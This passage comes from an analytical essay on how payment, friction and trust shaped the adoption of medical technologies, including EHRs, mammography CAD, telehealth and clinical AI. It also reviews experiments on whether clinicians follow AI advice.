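Adoption also sped up by 3.2 percentage points a year at hospitals the law didn't pay, perhaps because the software was improving or getting more attention. Subtracting that from the 11.0-point increase at hospitals the law did pay leaves 7.8. According to AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals*, the researchers credit the law with 8 percentage points a year, which would add up to about 40 points over the five years from 2011 to 2015.

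The subtraction assumes that adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without the law. That is doubtful, because eligible hospitals were already adopting faster, and a technology often spreads more quickly once a fair number of organisations have it. Part of the 8 points may therefore be acceleration that would have happened anyway. The 8 points could also be an underestimate, because some ineligible hospitals belonged to the same chains as eligible ones, or exchanged patients with them, and may have bought an EHR because their partners did. Still, the gap is wide enough that the payments probably explain a good part of it.

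This is strong evidence for a third route to adoption. The EHR was not ten times better than paper on any documented measure, and it took a great deal of effort to use. In a study published in 2016, a team led by Christine Sinsky of the American Medical Association watched 57 doctors at work. The doctors spent 27% of their day face to face with patients and 49% on the EHR and other desk work. The team had no comparable observations from the paper era, so the study doesn't show how much of the desk work was new, but it does rule out the idea that doctors accepted the EHR because it was effortless.

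The government paid the hospital, and the hospital required its staff to use the software, so most staff didn't need to be convinced that it was worth using.

The researchers did not regard the law as a complete success. Healthcare Dive quotes their warning that "real challenges remain" in how easy the records are to use and how well they exchange data. In a university press release reprinted by Medical Xpress (2017), Adler-Milstein said that the programme might not feel like money well spent yet but would in a decade.

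### The withdrawal at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had tried something similar without any such payment. In the autumn of 2002 it introduced an order-entry system that its own staff had built for $34 million. The system was meant to reduce medical errors, and it caught some. For 20 years, one veteran doctor had been prescribing ten times the proper dose of a drug, and nurses had quietly corrected it each time. NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper* reports that the doctor at first assumed the computer was wrong.

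The hospital withdrew the system after three months, when several hundred doctors demanded it at a meeting with management. Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003) reports that they had complained that the system endangered patients and took too much work. Andrew Wachtel, a lung specialist, said a task that used to take 3 minutes of scribbling at the bedside now took 30 to 40. Another doctor timed colleagues with a stopwatch to prove that such complaints were exaggerated. Michael Langberg, the chief medical officer, concluded that the actual time almost didn't matter, because people's perception was different.

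Alerts caused the most trouble. Stephen Uman, an infectious disease specialist, tried to order 1 gram of the antibiotic vancomycin, a convenient amount for the pharmacy, and the computer rejected it because the recommended dose was 928 milligrams. According to the hospital's data, doctors withdrew 35% of the orders that triggered an alert. Its head of information services took this as a sign that the system was preventing harm. Some of the withdrawals probably did prevent harm, but the 35% might also include sensible orders that doctors cancelled and retyped in a form the computer would accept.

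This case supports the friction view better than any other in this group. The system offered a real safety benefit, mostly to patients and to nurses who no longer had to decipher handwriting, while doctors did the extra work. The hospital also made avoidable mistakes. It consulted only a fraction of its roughly 2,000 doctors, trained them too little and switched every ward at once. Paul Hackmeyer, an obstetrician who had built an electronic form for routine deliveries, found that "95 percent of what I did was one click away", so the friction depended partly on how much someone had prepared.

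But friction was only half the reason the doctors won. Many of them had private practices and merely used the hospital, so they were freer to refuse than employees were. Full-time staff doctors were more receptive, perhaps because they had more time or because Cedars-Sinai paid their salaries. The hospital also had no government bonus to lose by giving in. California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006* reported that it had decided not to try again before 2006. Doctors there now enter their orders in Epic's EHR.

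David Brailer, then the government's coordinator for health information technology, said that up to 30% of such projects failed, a figure repeated in California Healthline's *Newspapers Look at Challenges of Establishing Electronic Health Record Systems*. After 2011, a hospital that abandoned its system would have given up several million dollars in payments. But software and training had also improved by then, and more doctors had grown up with computers, so the payments don't explain all of the change.

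### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether each one needs a closer look. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, but three years later radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms.

Manufacturers of computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms considered Medicare coverage critical and lobbied Congress for it, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*, a report on research by Joshua Fenton and colleagues. Congress agreed in 2000, which led to an extra payment of $15 for each mammogram read with the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. By 2003 the fee was $19.13, so a centre that read 5,000 Medicare mammograms a year could collect about $96,000 more by using CAD on all of them.

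Among women aged 68 to 89 on Medicare, the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. By 2008, CAD was used in 74% of Medicare screening. Radiology Business reported that 92.3% of digital mammography facilities had CAD in 2016.

Fenton's group had published a warning in 2007, based on 43 facilities in three states, seven of which installed CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and doctors did about 20% more biopsies. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily have been chance. The software was new to the radiologists, who were mostly reading film.

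*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) dealt with most of these weaknesses. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
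| Sensitivity of radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result. The last row is the most worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software. They may have relaxed when CAD left a spot unmarked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that comparison because it covers only part of the data. Radiologists might also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was. CAD did help them find more early cancers confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 instead of 0.9), though many of these would never have become dangerous.

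Some of the evidence was more positive. In an editorial that Health Imaging summarises, Karla Kerlikowske of UCSF pooled earlier studies and estimated that CAD would find 50 more cancers per 100,000 women but cause 1,190 more false alarms. That would raise the detection rate in Lehman's data by about 12%. The plausible range therefore runs from slight harm to a small benefit, far short of a tenfold improvement.

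CAD is the strongest case of a medical technology spreading without improving care. It was on sale for three years before Medicare paid for it, and hardly anyone used it in that time, so its merits alone weren't enough to make it spread. It also failed on the measure its makers had chosen. Its one main function was to help radiologists find cancer, so it is harder to argue that CAD was ten times better in some other way than it is for the EHR, which has other functions such as sharing records between hospitals.

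CAD was almost effortless in one sense, as a defender of the popular claim could point out, because a radiologist only had to look at the marks and dismiss most of them. But Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

Digital mammography made CAD easier to use because the software could read the image directly, whereas staff had to scan each film first. In 2003, only 5% of the screening mammograms in Lehman's wider database were digital and read with CAD, but 26.9% of Medicare patients' mammograms were already read with CAD. Although the two groups of women differ, most of the early rise must have happened on film, before the software became convenient. The spread of digital machines may well explain much of the later growth.

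Radiologists also had reason to believe that CAD worked. Laboratory tests on selected mammograms had shown high sensitivity, and the FDA had approved it. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review of why clinics adopted the software, lists better detection rates alongside profit and time saved. Radiologists may therefore have adopted CAD for a gain that never arrived. But there was no tenfold improvement for them to respond to, and even enthusiasts expected an improvement of only about 20%.

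No group of American hospitals went without the Medicare fee, so there is no comparison like the one in the HITECH study. England is a loose substitute, because its National Health Service (NHS) runs breast screening as a public programme and doesn't pay a bonus for each scan read with software. After five years of evaluations, the NHS was still unconvinced by the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Jury is still out on U.K. CAD utilization*.

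CAD might have been more useful in England than in America. Two readers check each English mammogram, so software that replaced one of them would save a specialist's time. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested this in a randomized British trial of 31,057 women. One reader with CAD matched the detection rate of two readers but recalled more women for further tests, as AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* reported. American clinics normally used one reader, so CAD had no second reader to replace. It still spread further in America, where clinics received a fee for using it.

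Years of unfavourable studies did little to reduce the use of CAD. In 2008, a year after Fenton's warning, 91.4% of digital mammography facilities had it, and the share was about the same in 2016. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year. By then Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for CAD, and many private insurers paid over $20. UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution*, which presents an article by the physicians Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, reports that Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2018. Elmore and Lee want Medicare to tie payment for newer imaging AI to better outcomes for patients. The newer AI works differently from CAD and has its own trials.

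### Telehealth in 2020

Doctors could have seen patients by video for years before the COVID-19 pandemic, since patients already had phones and the software was free. But American doctors had little reason to, because Medicare mostly paid for a video visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic for it, which removed much of the convenience.

In March 2020 the government waived these restrictions. Patients could join appointments from home, anywhere in the country. Medicare paid the same rate as for an office visit and accepted ordinary phone calls for some services. Regulators also stopped penalising doctors for using everyday apps such as FaceTime, and many states let doctors treat patients across state lines.

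The Department of Health and Human Services counted about 840,000 telehealth visits in traditional Medicare in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, a 63-fold increase. Better video calling cannot explain an increase that large. The emergency brought payment for telehealth and, at the same time, made in-person visits dangerous or unavailable, because clinics had closed and patients were afraid of infection. In Gourville's terms, the old product had disappeared, as the dollar bill did in Canada.

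The tenfold rule could still be defended. For a frail patient in April 2020, a video call may have been ten times better than sitting in a waiting room. But this defence works only if "better" describes the whole situation rather than the tool, and then no engineer can meet the requirement by improving a product.

Telehealth use after the danger passed helps to separate the two causes. Nearly half the people in traditional Medicare used telehealth in the second quarter of 2020. By the last quarter of 2023 about one in eight did, although most of the relaxed rules were still in force. Most of the peak therefore depended on the emergency. Use was still far higher than in 2019, when there was roughly one telehealth visit for every forty people in the whole year. Payment probably sustained it, together with the habits and equipment that doctors and patients had acquired during the emergency.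 They had already made the one-off effort of learning to use video visits.

Telehealth use also varied with how well a video call suited the work. In 2020 telehealth made up about a third of visits to mental health specialists, 8% of primary care visits and 3% of visits to other specialists, although all of them had the same permission to bill. Psychiatrists can work mostly by talking, which isn't enough for a surgeon who needs to examine an abdomen. Payment and necessity led clinicians to start using telehealth, but friction, in the broad sense of what a clinician has to give up, seems to have determined who kept using it.

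The payments remained temporary, and Congress repeatedly extended them. When they lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, some health systems stopped booking video visits for Medicare patients, even though the technology and the effort of using it had not changed.

### How health systems pay for AI

*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) divides American payment for clinical AI by whether the buyer treats the tool as technology or as medical care. A hospital pays for technology from its IT budget and can't bill anyone for using it. When the tool counts as medical care, a billing code lets the hospital or clinic charge an insurer for each use.

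Software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina has such a code, 92229. Private insurers pay about 2.8 times as much for it as Medicare and Medicaid do. Fees for other tools follow no consistent rule. Insurers pay about the same for AI analysis of a breast ultrasound as for an ordinary ultrasound, but the payment for AI analysis of a heart scan can be two or three times what a patient would pay for the scan itself.

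Medicare also makes add-on payments to hospitals for new technology. It normally pays a hospital a fixed amount for a patient's stay, so the hospital bears the cost of an expensive new tool. The add-on covers part of the extra cost for two or three years. In 2020 Medicare granted an add-on of up to $1,040 per patient for software that detects a blocked brain artery on a scan and alerts the stroke team.

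Medicare has since taken several steps towards paying for software and AI but has not settled on a general rule. In 2025 it began paying for some digital mental health treatments that a clinician supplies. That summer it asked the public how it should pay for software and AI, because its formula for doctors' fees dates from a time when a practice's costs were mostly staff, rent and equipment. Since January 2026, AI analysis of plaque in the heart's arteries has had a permanent billing code, and Medicare set the hospital outpatient payment at about $950 per analysis. ACCESS, a separate ten-year programme that Medicare announced in December 2025, pays for results in chronic disease, such as lower blood pressure, regardless of the technology used.

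If computer-aided detection (CAD) is a guide, a fee of $950 gives hospitals a strong reason to use plaque analysis widely, whether or not it helps patients. Paying for results should discourage use that doesn't help patients, though it rewards whatever results Medicare decides to measure. A company could also improve its results by enrolling patients who were likely to get better anyway.

It is hard to establish whether clinicians use paid-for AI more than unpaid AI, because insurance claims record only what someone has billed and so omit unpaid tools, however popular. Jain and colleagues cite a count in which only two of more than 500 cleared devices had over 10,000 claims in four years. Both had billing codes, but other tools with codes had far fewer claims, which suggests that a code is not sufficient for wide use.

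Ambient scribes are the best evidence that a fee isn't necessary either. Jain and colleagues point out that a scribe licence "brings no new revenue to a provider", yet hospitals have bought scribes for thousands of doctors. Money still matters, but hospitals gain it indirectly, because a scribe helps to retain doctors, may make room for more appointments and can produce notes that support higher bills. For doctors, scribes fit the friction view well.

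Payment also affects which tools companies build. Some vendors take a share of the money their software saves or earns. This leaves the hospital with little financial risk, but a vendor paid from extra billing has an incentive to make patients look sicker in their records than they are. Jain and colleagues argue that the lack of suitable payment for clinical benefits has pushed buyers towards tools with financial benefits. They also warn that AI may raise costs without improving care. One of the paper's two lead authors works for a venture capital firm, but this warning is unfavourable to that industry.

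Germany has gone further than America in making insurers pay. A 2019 law lets doctors prescribe approved health apps like drugs, and requires the public insurers that cover about nine in ten Germans to pay for them. A company whose evidence is incomplete can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, while it gathers more. Most of the apps are treatment programmes for conditions such as depression or back pain. Few would count as clinical AI, but the policy is still a test of whether guaranteed payment creates demand.

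German patients activated fewer than 400,000 apps in the first three years, in a system that insures more than 70 million people. A doctor had to know that a suitable app existed and believe in it, and the patient then had to send the prescription to the insurer and wait for an activation code. The money went mainly to the app's maker, and the doctor earned little or nothing by prescribing it, unlike an American radiologist using CAD.

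## Experiments on whether clinicians trust and use AI advice

A fee can lead a hospital to adopt an AI tool, but clinicians still decide whether to act on its advice. If accuracy alone were enough to persuade them, experiment participants given advice better than their own judgement would mostly follow it and end up about as accurate as the AI.

### Radiologists who gave good advice too little weight

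In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI dates from 2019, well before the paper's latest version. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

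The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make radiologists more accurate.

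Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. The first is giving the AI too little weight. On a scale where 1 is the weight the evidence deserves, radiologists gave the AI's predictions 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI then gives a result that is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If that evidence is entirely new, the odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, and the radiologist should put the chance at 71%. With the weights in the study, the radiologist would put it at only 35%.

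The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so they often react to the same faint shadow. A radiologist who has already taken the shadow into account may then treat the AI's uncertain estimate as a new reason for suspicion. Underweighting alone can only waste good advice, but double counting can make a radiologist do worse than with no advice, which would explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

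Open distrust explains little of this. The radiologists had seen data on the AI's performance and fifty examples of its output, and only 16% said in a final survey that it was inaccurate. Most apparently believed in the tool but still gave it about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to both.

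The effect of AI assistance also varied widely between radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment. On a 100-point scale, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4 points, compared with unassisted errors of about 6 to 14 points. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI before predicted who would benefit. Radiologists gained more on cases where the AI's predictions were closer to the truth.

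Weaker radiologists didn't reliably gain more either, although many people expect them to. A study can find this pattern by accident if it uses the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, because a doctor who was unlucky the first time looks weak and then appears to get better. When Yu and colleagues made this error on purpose, they found a strong but false link between low skill and larger gains. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, did find that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, so it matters how the underlying studies measured skill.

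### Has the gap between doctors and chatbots closed?

The best-known chatbot experiment had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half with GPT-4 and their usual references and half with only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

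That result is out of date because both the models and the ways of using them have changed. In the same group's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do next for a patient instead of making a diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for doctors to work with a chatbot. Seventy clinicians pasted each case into a customised GPT-4, either before forming an opinion or afterwards, together with their own answers. When clinicians had answered first, the program listed where its analysis and theirs agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. Clinicians who used the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first, using ordinary references, scored 75% before seeing the AI's output and 82%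 afterwards, though some of that gain may come from taking a second look at the case. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggest that its analysis was biased towards those answers.

In a trial in Pakistan, all 58 physicians first took a 20-hour course on using AI and recognising its mistakes. LUMS, the Lahore university that led the work, reports that those given GPT-4o then scored 71%, compared with 43% for those using conventional online resources. GPT-4o alone did better than the physicians using it, but physicians beat it in 31% of cases, often because it had missed a warning sign or something about the patient's circumstances. Because both groups took the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have gained less from GPT-4o.

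Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the newest model in these trials, with 101 American generalist physicians in April 2026, for an extended version of their 2025 paper *First, do NOHARM*. The cases came from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but many made little use of it, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out good recommendations the AI gave them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI.

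Results in dermatology were similar. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time.

| Trial | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
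|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Pakistani trial (LUMS) | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | Above 71% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 with cited sources | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so scores are comparable mainly within a row. The gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone has narrowed but not closed. Doctors now usually score higher with AI than without it, which they didn't in 2024, but they didn't outscore the AI alone in any of these trials. In Everett's trial, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Better models raise both scores, so the gap can persist even as doctors improve.

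The size of the gain is still uncertain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, could pool only two studies that scored diagnosis and management together. The average gain was 4.9 points, but they estimated that the effect in a new setting could range from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement when radiologists had AI help.

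### Written cases and volunteers

The scoring may exaggerate how much doctors lose by not following AI. Experts usually grade answers against a list of appropriate steps, which favours a chatbot because it tends to write down every reasonable step, including obvious ones that a doctor may leave unsaid. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it, and that many of the missing steps concerned counselling and follow-up.

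Written cases also make the AI's task easier, because someone has already questioned the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them up, which is much of a doctor's work. Participants have no patients waiting and can't harm anyone, so they may experiment more than they would in a clinic, or try less hard. They are also volunteers, and in Everett's trial 91% were open to using AI for complex reasoning before they started. Low use in such a group is therefore stronger evidence about clinicians in general than high use.

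*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested AI advice in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. But the doctors without AI couldn't look anything up, which makes the tool look better by comparison, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

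### Distrust after an error

People may abandon a good tool because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as students' performance, and let them stake their payment on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had watched the model make forecasts, some of them inevitably wrong, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the human. They forgave human mistakes more easily. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

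The participants weren't clinicians choosing how to treat a patient, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if clinicians react the same way, greater accuracy can delay the problem without removing it. A doctor who uses a 95% accurate tool on 20 patients a day will encounter about one error a day. If the tool made a tenth as many errors, the doctor would still encounter one about every two working weeks.

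### Automation bias

Doctors who neglect good advice can also show automation bias, which means accepting bad advice when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers offered 44 physicians in Pakistan ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course, and none had to use the recommendations. Physicians scored 84.9% without the planted errors and 73.3% with them. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases, so it was probably about 28 points on the three with errors. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

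Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. These figures are compatible with Yu's, because senior radiologists may be better at rejecting bad advice but also have less to gain from good advice.

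In the dermatology trial, the same doctors sometimes rejected correct AI advice and sometimes accepted wrong advice. Physicians adopted the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted its answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Telling these doctors to trust the AI more would presumably have raised the first figure and lowered the second.

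If the physicians had always taken the AI's answer, they would still have been right more often, in 644 of 736 decisions instead of 608. Only the AI was right in 171 decisions, and only the physician was right in 48. Always following the AI would have meant giving up all 48 of those correct answers, while the physicians actually gave up 17. A hospital that minds errors caused by following the AI more than those physicians already make, or fears being sued for them, could reasonably prefer the lower score.

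### Do explanations help doctors reject bad advice?

Showing clinicians the reasons behind AI advice may not help them spot bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged written cases of sudden breathing failure. Their baseline accuracy was 73%. A deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, some of them plainly irrelevant, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

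Cited sources are a more natural kind of explanation for physicians. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted the AI's answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, physicians resisted the AI's answer 92% of the time if they thought no source supported it and 35% of the time if they thought one did.

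Relying on the sources was sensible, since the AI was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians who rated its answer thought the sources supported it, and on 66% of the others. But a wrong answer with a plausible citation is more persuasive than a wrong answer alone. The second comparison rests on 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to judge that its sources supported it.

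Researchers have also tried displays meant to make the AI's answers easier to check. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), radiologists did best with such a display when the AI was right, but wrong predictions lowered accuracy with every display tested. Explanations seem to help doctors reject bad advice only when the explanation is visibly bad. An explanation that looks good whether or not the answer is correct only makes the AI more persuasive.

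### The time cost of checking

Suppose a radiologist needs 180 seconds to read a scan and 10 seconds to read the AI's answer. If hospital policy or caution leads the radiologist to read the whole scan anyway, each case takes 190 seconds, however accurate the AI is. The AI may still catch something the radiologist missed, but it doesn't save time.

Suppose the AI marks the spot that led to its answer, and a 30-second look reveals any mistake. At 90% accuracy, one scan in ten needs a full reading, so the average time is 10 + 30 + 18 = 58 seconds. With a tenth as many errors, the average is about 42 seconds. The easier check saves 132 seconds per scan, and the tenfold improvement in accuracy saves another 16.

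If the AI reports a blood clot, the radiologist can check the place it marks, but if it reports no clot, the radiologist has to search the whole scan to be sure. In a hospital where most scans are normal, most of the AI's answers are therefore hard to check.

In experiments, clinicians seldom save time by consulting AI. Radiologists in Agarwal's study took 4% longer with it, about 7 seconds per patient, and consultations in the Spanish simulation took 10.7% longer. Physicians in the management trial spent about two extra minutes on each case. In Goh's first trial, physicians averaged 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without it, but *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the difference was not significant. Wang and colleagues pooled three studies and found no overall difference in time.

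*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, increases as the machine's output becomes harder to verify. If so, a busy doctor with a hard-to-check tool must either spend scarce time checking its output or trust it blindly.

### How colleagues and juries judge doctors

Doctors who follow AI advice can also lose the respect of colleagues. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians to rate a doctor described in a written case. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the doctor scored about 5.9 when the description didn't mention AI, about 5.0 when the doctor used generative AI only to check a decision, and about 3.8 when the doctor relied mainly on it. The case gave no sign that the AI's advice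 was poor, so the lower ratings were for using AI at all. This effect may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

A doctor's legal risk in accepting or rejecting AI advice depends on what the AI recommended. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a patient was harmed. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Jurors judged a doctor who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than one who rejected it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

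People are more likely to blame a radiologist for a missed diagnosis if the radiologist overruled an AI that was right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, about 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. That last figure fell to about half when participants also learned how often the AI's flags were wrong.

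Mock-jury studies may not predict real verdicts, because mock jurors read a short summary and decide alone, while real jurors hear lawyers and experts and argue with one another. But a radiologist can see the legal risk without an exact forecast of the verdict. Agreeing with a doubtful AI flag leads to an extra test, while dismissing it leaves a record that a lawyer could use later. Colleagues' opinions, in contrast, discourage doctors from following the tool. Neither pressure depends much on the tool's accuracy, so a more accurate version wouldn't necessarily change how often doctors follow it.

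### Does accuracy earn trust?

Clinicians' trust in AI may grow over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They had presumably seen many of its errors by then, so a mistake doesn't always cause lasting distrust. But the software may have improved, or the radiologists may have started looking less carefully.

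People's beliefs about a tool's accuracy seem to matter as well as its actual accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their opinions after AI advice, participants appeared to give the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate. But they still held on to their first assessments when the AI was often more accurate than they were.

Wu and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the popular claim. Their physicians had free access to one of the best models available through a chat window, and many barely used it. The model was more accurate than they were and took little effort to open, though reading and checking its advice took more. No trial here tested a tool that was ten times better. Even in Goh's first trial, GPT-4 fell 8 points short of a perfect score and the doctors fell 26 short, a threefold difference. These experiments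 can't rule out that a tenfold gain would persuade doctors, but they give little reason to think it would be enough by itself.

Doctors can't observe a tool's accuracy directly. They see whether its output matches their own judgment, and when it doesn't, they often never learn which was correct. In the clot study, when radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. Treatment may have dissolved some of those clots, so even a later scan doesn't always show which original reading was correct. If a hospital told its doctors how their disagreements with the AI turned out, they would have a reason to trust a more accurate tool and a way to notice a less accurate one.

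## Trials that change the effort and leave the advice alone

Physicians in the chatbot experiments left much good advice unused, but those experiments mostly varied whether people had the advice. The studies that come closest to changing only the effort of using advice are about clinical decision support. Most of them test simple reminders and rules, and a few test AI.

Three kinds of effort matter here: effort to start, such as training before the first use; effort per use, which recurs with every patient; and effort imposed on colleagues, such as the nurse who follows up an alert. Lowering one can raise another.

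The effort of starting to use a tool may be the easiest kind to overcome. Duke University's health system required training when it launched Scout, a language model that searches and summarises patients' records, across its hospitals. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that new users rose from 2.9 to 61.0 a day at the launch. Opening the tool to everyone presumably caused most of the increase, but the training evidently didn't deter many people. Over 11 months, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks, an average of about 31 each.

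### Advice that arrives by itself

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 randomised trials of decision support, with about 6,000 clinicians. Decision support significantly improved practice in 68% of the trials. Of the systems that gave clinicians advice automatically, 75% succeeded, compared with none of those that required clinicians to seek it out.

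Four features independently predicted success: giving advice automatically as part of the workflow, giving it at the time and place of the decision, recommending an action instead of only assessing the patient, and running on a computer (the review also covered paper systems). Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 succeeded, compared with roughly half of the others. Changes to the content seemed to matter less. Systems worked about equally well whether or not designers worded the advice more strongly, made it more specific or added citations.

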